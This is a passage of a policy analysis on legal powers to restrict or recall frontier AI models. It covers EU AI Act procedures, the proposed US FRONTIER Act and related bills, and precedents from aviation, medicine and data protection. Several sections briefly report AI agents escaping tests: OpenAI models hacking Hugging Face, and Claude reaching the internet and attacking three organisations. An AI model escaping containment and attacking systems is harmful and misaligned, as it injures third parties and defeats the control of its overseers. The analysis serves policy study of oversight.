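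Anthropic settled with the Commerce Department in June in much the same way, but the European procedure limits what officials can obtain, because commitments under Article 93 must address a systemic risk at Union level. Anthropic's new classifier would qualify, but its promise to set aside computing power for government research probably would not. A developer that fears a recall may still offer more than the Commission could have ordered, and it will find those terms hard to challenge later because it volunteered them.

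### How a request becomes binding

Although Article 93 describes the Commission as "requesting" measures, these can end a product's sales in 27 countries, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer can incur the same fine for breaking the Act's other rules for these models, not answering an information request, or refusing access for an evaluation.

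However, a company that earned more from its European customers than it stood to lose could in principle pay the fine and keep serving them. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with each day of disobedience. Article 101 refers to "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting the amount, but the paragraph that gives the Commission its power provides only for fines. The Commission might be able to fine a company again for continued refusal, though the Act does not explicitly provide for this. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic threatened criminal as well as civil penalties, which is a stronger reason to comply within hours.

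### Hearings and court review

Developers' procedural rights depend on whether the Commission wants to restrict a model or impose a fine. For restrictions, *Article 94*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, applies Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on policing unsafe products. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, communicate it to the company without delay and explain how to appeal. Before acting, it must give the company at least 10 working days to be heard. It can skip this step if the matter is too urgent, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

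The developer has more detailed rights when the Commission plans a fine. The Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reported in March that a draft of the rules had allowed only 14 days. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the rest of the file in full. None of this expressly applies to a withdrawal. A developer facing a fine of 3% of its turnover therefore has more time and more access to the evidence than one facing the loss of its European market, even though losing the market could easily cost more.

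Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions only in the EU's own courts. The General Court in Luxembourg hears such cases first, and either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. According to *Recital 169*, the courts can review all of the Commission's decisions under the Act. The judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. For other decisions, they check legality and can annul an unlawful measure, but they do not write a replacement.

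It is less clear whether a developer can immediately challenge a "request" to withdraw a model under Article 93, because the AI Act does not call the request a decision. A court would probably allow the challenge, since the developer would otherwise have to disobey and wait for a fine before a judge could decide whether the request was lawful.

### Enforcement since August

The AI Office used its new powers within the month, when it sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered safety and security, including external evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went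 to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could wrongly suggest that answering was optional. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a "simple" request about certain AI systems, as opposed to models. Under Article 91, however, the developer of a general-purpose model must supply the information the Commission requests or risk a fine.

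Attention then shifted to AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools, that had escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during security tests and attacked three organisations. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission was also setting up its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what developers told it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

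Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the scientific panel on 9 October. The AI Office sent requests to Anthropic and OpenAI on the panel's advice, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Such advice is not a qualified alert, and there is no public sign that the panel has ever issued one. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that each company had replied to two requests from the Commission by 24 November.

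On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings can end in a fine, but they do not themselves restrict a model. They could anger President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

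### Acting in an emergency

More than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still reading answers. It may not have been in a hurry, since the attack was over, but its ordinary procedure is slow even when nobody delays. The 10 working days for a hearing alone would have taken up most of the 18 days for which the Commerce Department blocked Fable 5. Other European laws allow faster action, such as the Italian data-protection authority's move against ChatGPT in 2023.

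The Commission's procedural rules have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 5(3) allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission doesn't need an alert or an evaluation to do this, only a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, meaning that an infringement appears to exist on a first look at the evidence.

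The Commission's power to issue interim orders is the closest European counterpart to Lutnick's letter, and it might not survive a challenge. The AI Act's articles on alerts, information requests, evaluations, measures and fines do not mention interim orders. The Commission created the power in rules based on two provisions under which it sets arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. A developer could argue that a ban on supplying its model falls under neither provision. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict models and that Article 18 provides for urgent measures without a prior hearing. But a restriction under Article 93 starts as a request, and Article 18 only covers when an authority may postpone a hearing.

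The Commission can order interim measures "before opening proceedings", so on a literal reading it can no longer do so once it formally opens a case. Article 5(3) also sets no expiry date for these measures, which is a strange omission for an order based on an initial assessment. Nor can the Commission order them because of a danger alone, without an apparent infringement. If a developer had followed every rule and its model still turned out to be dangerous, the Commission would have to argue that the danger itself showed poor risk assessment.

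### Models that are not on the European market

The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market is of little use against a model that was never placed on it. Recital 97 of the AI Act, which gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes, excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market. It also exempts a company's own model when used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory could therefore use a highly capable unreleased model to help build its successor, and the Commission could not stop this by withdrawing the model from the market.

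*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents involving escaped agents. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. But the Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. When a model breaks into a server, nobody has supplied it in Europe, even if the break-in has effects there.

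The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks, including those that arise from development. OpenAI and Anthropic have such models on the European market, so these duties already apply to them. The Commission could treat a model's escape during testing as a failure of risk assessment. That might justify a fine or a demand for better containment, but it would be difficult to use it to justify recalling a model that no customer has.

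The Union has even less power over models available only abroad, because "making available" refers to the Union market. OpenAI's limited release in June went only to users in the United States, so it would have fallen outside the definition, even though someone there could use such a model to attack a hospital in Lyon.

If the European Union withdrew a model, users elsewhere could still use it, including against European targets, while European security teams could no longer use it to find their own weaknesses. The Commission could therefore protect Europeans from a dangerous cyber model more effectively by persuading the developer to fix it worldwide than by removing it from the European market. Its main leverage is the developer's wish to keep selling in Europe, and it has none over a company willing to stay out of that market.

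## Proposed American laws and the steps of an emergency order

Several bills in Congress would give the federal government an explicit power to block frontier models. One of them, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), sets out the steps officials would follow to use that power. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on an online forum, describes it as the core of a broader draft they released in June, without the parts on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Most of the bill covers transparency, incident reports and audits, but Section 8 adds emergency orders.

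The bill would give the power to issue these orders to the Secretary of Commerce, who restricted Fable 5 in June. A useful test of section 8 is therefore to ask what Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to do differently in that case if the bill had been law.

### What the Secretary must find and put in writing

Under the bill as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the Secretary may suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is "present or impending". The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times Anthropic's proposed threshold. Because an order can cover internal use, the Secretary could stop a company from running an unreleased model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission would struggle to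 do this.

An order can be limited to one category of users, one purpose or one channel of access, and it can depend on whether the developer has certain model safeguards in place. The Secretary could, for example, forbid a release only until a filter blocks a particular technique. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to choose the narrowest order that would work.

For a full finding, the Secretary must write down the facts and the principal reasons. If the Secretary has published relevant test methods, the department must also apply them and attach the results. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any, because without published methods the department never has to produce a technical assessment. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but appoints that person and can overrule them.

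The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain a licensed private evaluator. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an evaluator that considers a model an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

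Every order must identify the developer and the models, describe the dangerous practice "with reasonable particularity", and state the restrictions and a timeline for compliance. It must also give the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. The bill would have given Anthropic, on the first day, the reasons that Lutnick left out of his June letter and the criteria that four House members later had to ask him for. The government might still have blocked the model for a while, because the Secretary can issue an order even when a fix is available.

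The order takes effect when the department serves it on the developer. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. It covers modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs, including those made by distillation. But it would not bind a foreign laboratory that distilled the model by itself, or someone who had downloaded published weights months earlier, because neither would be acting together with the developer.

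### Acting before the full finding

The Secretary can act faster through a provisional order, which requires a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk but no technical assessment. The department must normally warn the developer first, hear its side and give it an opportunity to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to allow it, but must then offer the developer that opportunity promptly after serving the order.

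Anthropic and the administration still dispute what happened before Lutnick's letter, and this rule would have left a written record of it. But it sets no minimum time for a developer to fix a problem, so officials could still act within two hours of the developer's refusal, as Emil Michael said they did with Anthropic.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model blocked, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one ends, this time with the full written finding. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, if the facts at each renewal support a new finding.

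The bill prohibits a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. The strength of this protection depends on what counts as a material difference. A newly discovered jailbreak might qualify, and if narrow jailbreaks are as common as Anthropic says, officials would seldom have to wait long for one.

The Secretary must lift an order, in whole or in part, once the developer meets the stated criteria or the imminent catastrophic risk has otherwise ended. Developers can apply to have an order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. A Secretary who followed these rules could not keep a model offline to obtain unrelated concessions, such as the computing power that Anthropic offered in June.

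### From day 0 to day 135

If the developer and the department both use all the time they have, and the Secretary issues and serves the provisional order on the same day, the procedure runs as follows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to send Congress the order and its preliminary basis |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request an expedited hearing |
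| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 55 | Deadline for a court to set a schedule, if the developer sued on day 45 |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

A developer can speed this up by requesting the hearing immediately. The Secretary then has until day 30 to decide, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision, so by day 37 the department must either issue a final order or let the block end. If the Secretary misses the day-30 deadline, the department cannot issue a final order while the request is pending, and the provisional order still ends on day 45. This is a good feature of the bill because officials cannot prolong a block by delaying.

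At the hearing, the developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the hearing takes place inside the department. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision on an order that the Secretary issued a few weeks earlier. Customers who depend on the model have no right to a hearing.

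Congress learns about an order much sooner than the public does. Within three days, the Secretary must send a copy to the House and Senate Judiciary Committees and to the two committees that oversee commerce. The Secretary does not have to publish provisional orders, but must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and must justify any redactions. Under these rules, the committees would have received the preliminary case against Fable 5 by 15 June, while the public might have had to wait until 30 June, when the department lifted the restrictions. If the order had lapsed instead, the Secretary would have had to notify Congress within a week but would not have had to publish anything.

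### Forty-five days without ordinary court review

Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether a developer could use this exception to argue that a particular order was unconstitutional.

The ban on review could therefore last up to 45 days, two and a half times as long as the Fable 5 suspension. An Anthropic customer challenged Lutnick's letter in court 11 days after he sent it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would have had to dismiss an ordinary challenge like that as premature.

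A court can review a provisional order only after a final order follows, so a Secretary who blocked a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse would not have to defend it in court, except against constitutional claims. Losing the first six weeks of a new model's sales could seriously harm a developer, so an administration could use a provisional order to punish a company.

A developer might instead sue under a separate clause that covers official actions that do not comply with section 8, for instance if the Secretary gave no warning and no written explanation for skipping it. But the ban on reviewing provisional orders is explicit, so a judge would probably apply it even then.

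Congress could let courts review provisional orders from the first day under the rules the bill already sets for final orders. Filing a lawsuit does not suspend a final order, and the court can overturn one only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. These rules address the danger of involving judges early. Few judges could assess evidence about a biological weapon within days, and one who mistakenly suspended an order might allow a developer to publish weights that nobody could recall. Under the same rules, a model subject to a provisional order would stay offline unless the government's case was plainly inadequate, which would justify lifting the order.

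A final order can be challenged only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must handle the case as quickly as possible. The losing side has 30 days to appeal. A developer that disobeys a final order can't defend itself in enforcement proceedings by arguing that the order is invalid. The civil penalty is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. People who willfully violate an order face up to ten years in prison.

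### Closing the other routes

Without further rules, a Secretary who found this procedure inconvenient could go back to export controls. The bill tries to prevent this by making section 8 the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A block that bypassed the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

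The clause covers any action that has the "purpose or effect" of limiting or placing conditions on a developer's use or release of a model. This may be broad enough to cover informal requests like the one that led OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. But a company that agreed to such a request in order to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue.

Officials could more easily avoid the clause by giving a different reason. It applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is all or a substantial part of their reason for acting. A future Secretary could cite foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, without mentioning catastrophe. The clause also wouldn't apply to a danger that officials describe as serious but not imminent. They would therefore have more freedom to use other laws against a lesser danger than against a greater one.

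A judge could consider reasons beyond the one officials stated. David Sacks's comparison with a cyber weapon, for example, suggests that officials were thinking about catastrophic risk in June. But a developer would need such evidence each time. Congress could avoid this by extending the clause to every block that officials impose for safety or security reasons.

### Other ways to design the power

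The proposals differ most in what must happen before the government can block a model and in whether the model stays on the market while officials decide.

| Proposal | What leads to a block | Who decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders |
| Anthropic's framework | One of four listed violations | An agency or a court | Equal treatment; fast court review |
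| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident in use | Department of Homeland Security | Consultation first; excludes incidents in tests |
| American AI Security Act | Unfinished review or unmet recommendations | National Security Agency, under Commerce rules | Release if the government misses its deadline |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Unfinished testing | Department of Energy | Applies above a computing threshold |
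| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No federal approval | A new regulator | Pause until rules exist; permanent ban on superintelligence |

Anthropic offers several options for Congress to combine. Under one, the agency would have to sue for any remedy. In an emergency it could block a model first, but the block would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The FRONTIER Act also has a provisional stage, but the Secretary confirms the order and the developer has to go to court afterwards. Anthropic's version protects better against a vindictive administration, because officials would have to persuade a judge outside that administration.

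The second option is more doubtful. It would forbid the agency to rely on its own assessment of the risk and limit it to four violations:

- the developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the model's safeguards.

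These are easier to verify than a prediction about a catastrophe. But researchers at another company might find a dangerous weakness three days after a release, as Amazon's researchers reportedly did with Fable 5. If the developer had published everything and its evaluator had been satisfied, the agency could do nothing until the developer or the evaluator changed its mind. This would give great influence to evaluators, whom developers would normally hire themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in this option, since Lutnick's order against its own model rested on a risk that no evaluator had publicly confirmed.

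### A kill switch that might miss its target

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's civil penalty for a single daily violation.

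The bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

New models might also be exempt. A covered system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and the company that offers it must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement exempts every model in its first months on the market. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Lutnick restricted it. The exemption might not apply if "system" means a whole product line such as Claude, which had been earning money for years, rather than a single model.

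Still, the Act requires developers to keep a working shutdown mechanism. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section has no such requirement, even though an emergency order is of little use if the developer cannot carry it out.

### Review before release

Two of the bills, Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House), would keep a model off the market for as long as officials take to test or review it.

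Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, propose a way to avoid the delay. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before releasing them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model without them if the government failed to finish in time.

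This prevents an overworked agency from blocking models by default, but it could also let a dangerous model reach the public because the NSA was short of staff. The bill would work much better alongside emergency orders, which would still let officials act on a danger they discovered on day 61.

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. Under the blueprint, the evaluator could not block a model, so a bad result would stop a release only if the developer decided to wait or officials used some other power. This separates technical judgments from coercion, and testers may get more cooperation if they can't punish the company they are testing. But if Congress adopted such a plan without limiting export controls, the government would still block models as it did in June.

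### What states can and cannot do

States have so far focused on disclosure, as in California's S.B. 53, rather than on powers to stop a release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois has also passed a bill on frontier model safety.

Section 9 of the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The audit provision also covers any requirement related to catastrophic risk that developers obtain official approval before releasing a model. A state therefore could not create its own licensing system for frontier models.

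States would keep their powers over general consumer protection, the safety of minors and the AI their agencies buy. A state could stop its welfare office from using a model it considered dangerous, but it couldn't require the developer to get a certificate before selling the model to everyone else. A state law that allowed emergency shutdowns but required no license does not clearly fall into any of the three areas. It might survive section 9, although a state would face other legal objections if it tried to switch off a national service.

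Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's own framework. The technology industry's lobby wants a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates the benefit to the federal budget at about $600 billion through 2035, based on its own assumptions about how fast businesses will adopt AI.

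### Prospects after the November elections

The FRONTIER Act began with bipartisan support, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, with new language on keeping models contained. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill.

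On 19 November she released a summary of a revised version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, she also plans to expand incident reporting and to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. She has not released the full text, but none of the reported changes concerns the 45 days without ordinary court review.

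Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She could then lose more votes than his, because industry hopes to gain a single national standard from the bill, and companies have less reason to support new audits if they must also follow every stricter state law. But Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further. He is drafting his own testing and audit bill and wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends on 3 January. Any of these bills that does not pass by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

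From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but under the usual Senate rules they would need four Republicans to end debate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would require two-thirds of each chamber, including about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

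Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back and encourages companies to police themselves, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He has another reason to oppose the FRONTIER Act, because its exclusivity clause would weaken the threat of export controls that his officials use to make developers cooperate. Democrats also have a reason to hesitate, because Trump's Commerce Secretary would have the power to issue emergency orders until January 2029. As the bill stands, a company that the Secretary targeted would have to wait up to 45 days before it could bring an ordinary challenge in court.

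## Emergency stop orders in aviation, medicine and data protection

Supporters of a power to block AI models often compare it with the powers regulators already have over aircraft and medicines. When Dario Amodei called for such a power in June 2026, he named cars, airplanes and drugs as "the best analogy", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power* (2026). People usually draw the comparison to support checks before release, but regulators that approve products in advance also need a way to correct their mistakes. Officials stopped the Boeing 737 MAX, the diabetes drug phenformin and the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after all three had passed such checks. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT did not follow an earlier approval, and it is the closest of the four precedents to a block on an AI model.

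| Case | Harm known when officials acted | Time to act | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin, 1977 | An estimated 4 to 60 deaths a month | About nine months after official advisers called for its removal | Permanent |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 346 deaths in two crashes | 135 days after the first crash, 3 after the second | 20 months |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | Six cases of a rare clotting disorder, one fatal | About six weeks after authorisation | 10 days |
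| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A data breach | 10 days after the breach | 29 days |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane of the same type crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first said it had no data showing the jets were unsafe. It grounded them on 13 March, hours after Canada had joined some 40 other countries in barring the plane (Miller and Gillies, 2019). President Trump announced the decision himself (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*).

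The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), described two new pieces of evidence. Wreckage from the second crash showed how the plane was configured just after take-off, and better satellite data showed its flight path. Together they indicated "some similarities" with the first crash and a possible shared cause. The two crashes had killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the whole fleet on a low standard of proof, before it knew why the planes had crashed.

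The order took effect immediately, without a hearing, and had no end date. Planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, testing and repairs, which allowed Boeing to work on the fault. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

The FAA eventually found that the crashes had a common cause. It proposed corrections in August 2020, considered public comments, and approved a changed design on 17 November, according to the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). It rescinded the order the next day, but airlines had to train pilots and carry out maintenance before flying the planes again.

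Grounding the MAX after the first crash might have saved 157 lives. But one crash can have many causes, and a regulator that grounded every aircraft type after a single crash would ground many safe ones. The FAA doesn't always wait for deaths before it grounds a type. The last new type it grounded before the MAX was the Boeing 787 in 2013, after a series of non-fatal battery fires, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

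### Phenformin and the "imminent hazard"

Phenformin controlled blood sugar in adults with diabetes, but it could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. In October 1976, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unanimously recommended taking it off the market. In April 1977, the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned Health Secretary Joseph Califano to suspend it under an emergency power that no secretary had ever used. He could suspend a drug immediately if he found an "imminent hazard to the public health", and the manufacturer would get an expedited hearing afterwards. The law did not allow him to delegate the decision.

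Califano took three months to suspend phenformin. The FDA heard evidence from manufacturers and doctors at a public hearing in May, then reanalysed the data. It estimated that the drug might be killing between 4 and 60 patients a month, and that between 10 and 700 people could die before the ordinary withdrawal procedure ended. Even the lowest estimate implied a death rate five times that of other widely used drugs known to cause deaths when used properly, so officials could justify the suspension without knowing which estimate was right.

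Califano issued his order on 25 July and gave doctors 90 days to move most patients to other treatments. He also arranged a limited supply for the few patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks. At the FDA's estimated monthly rate, 12 to 180 people could have died during those 90 days, though the number would presumably have fallen as patients stopped taking the drug. Califano accepted this risk because ending treatment abruptly could also have harmed patients.

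Seven doctors and six patients sued, but in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) a federal judge, Corcoran, refused to suspend the order against phenformin. The plaintiffs argued that an imminent hazard had to be a crisis, and that this was not one because the government had long had much of the data. Corcoran held that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely before the ordinary procedure finished. He also held that Califano could act against phenformin first even if other drugs were equally dangerous. On that reasoning, Anthropic could not have defeated the June order merely by showing that competitors' models had the same abilities as Fable 5.

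Doctors had documented 306 cases of lactic acidosis linked to phenformin by the time it left the American market. Twenty years later, *Lactic acidosis induced by phenformin is still a public health problem* (Enia, Garozzo and Zoccali, 1997) found only sporadic reports in the North American literature since the withdrawal, about patients who had received the drug abroad. Published reports undercount cases, but we would expect them to nearly disappear if the suspension worked. In Italy, where the paper was written, phenformin was still causing harm. Swedish data also suggest that the drug was unusually dangerous. *Epidemiology of adverse drug reactions to phenformin and metformin* (Bergman, Boman and Wiholm, 1978) found that phenformin and related drugs accounted for 0.6% of reported adverse drug reactions between 1965 and 1977 but 6% of the fatal ones, and that phenformin caused all of those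 deaths.

The phenformin case also gave later officials a basis for comparison. Health Secretary Margaret Heckler used it when she declined to find that two anti-inflammatory drugs were an imminent hazard and asked for new labels instead. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that the FDA put deaths from the two drugs at 16 per million users, against the 60 to 1,000 that Heckler cited for phenformin. Outsiders could compare these numbers and judge whether she was consistent. Nobody can judge the order against Fable 5 this way, because the Commerce Department published no measure of risk for any model.

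### The pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. After more than 6.8 million doses had been given, they had received six reports of a rare and severe form of blood clotting, all in women between 18 and 48. The agencies recommended the pause but did not order it, yet vaccination sites across the country stopped using the vaccine almost at once.

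The agencies used the pause to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. By 23 April they knew of 15 cases, three of them fatal. A committee of outside experts discussed the evidence in public that day and recommended resuming vaccination. The agencies agreed and added a warning about the clots. In May 2022, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another one, which suggests that the first six reports reflected a real problem.

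Critics of the pause feared that it would put people off vaccination. In a survey by the health research organisation KFF later that month, fewer than half of American adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with about two-thirds for each of its main rivals. But the survey can't separate the effect of the pause from that of the clots, because respondents had heard about both, and they might have trusted the vaccine even less if officials had kept quiet. Daily vaccinations in the United States also started falling in mid-April, but that doesn't show how many people the pause deterred, because by then many of the people keenest on a vaccine had already had one.

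### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' data. Ten days later, the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He objected that the company had not told people about its use of their data and had no proper legal basis for training on it. He also objected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate answers about people and did not check users' ages (Garante 2023, English translation). OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy (European Audiovisual Observatory).

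The president acted alone, under a procedure for cases too urgent to wait for a meeting of the authority's four-member panel. The order would have lapsed unless the panel ratified it within 30 days. In a mailing-list discussion preserved by Benedetto (2023), the lawyer Carlo Blengino complained that the president had not explained why the case was so urgent. The objection was fair, since ChatGPT had been available for four months and most of the alleged violations did not depend on the recent breach.

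The panel ratified the order on 8 April, three days after meeting OpenAI's managers by video. On 11 April it published nine measures (Garante, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*) and promised to suspend the block once OpenAI carried out the first seven. These included an explanation of how OpenAI used personal data, ways for people to object or have errors corrected, and an age gate. An information campaign and a plan for stronger age checks could come after ChatGPT returned. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) described the improvements in transparency that the Garante had announced. Nobody counted how many people the order protected, so the changes OpenAI made are its only measurable result.

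The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. In March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because the Garante had lost jurisdiction over the case. Ireland's data-protection authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, and the judge held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland. She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law or whether the 2023 order was valid. She noted that European data-protection law lets national authorities take urgent provisional measures outside the normal division of responsibilities.

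According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled fine had been the only final decision of its kind in Europe. Three years after Italy's month-long block of ChatGPT, no court had ruled on the allegations behind it. A developer that fixes the alleged problems to get a block lifted may never find out whether the authority was right.

### What could carry over to AI

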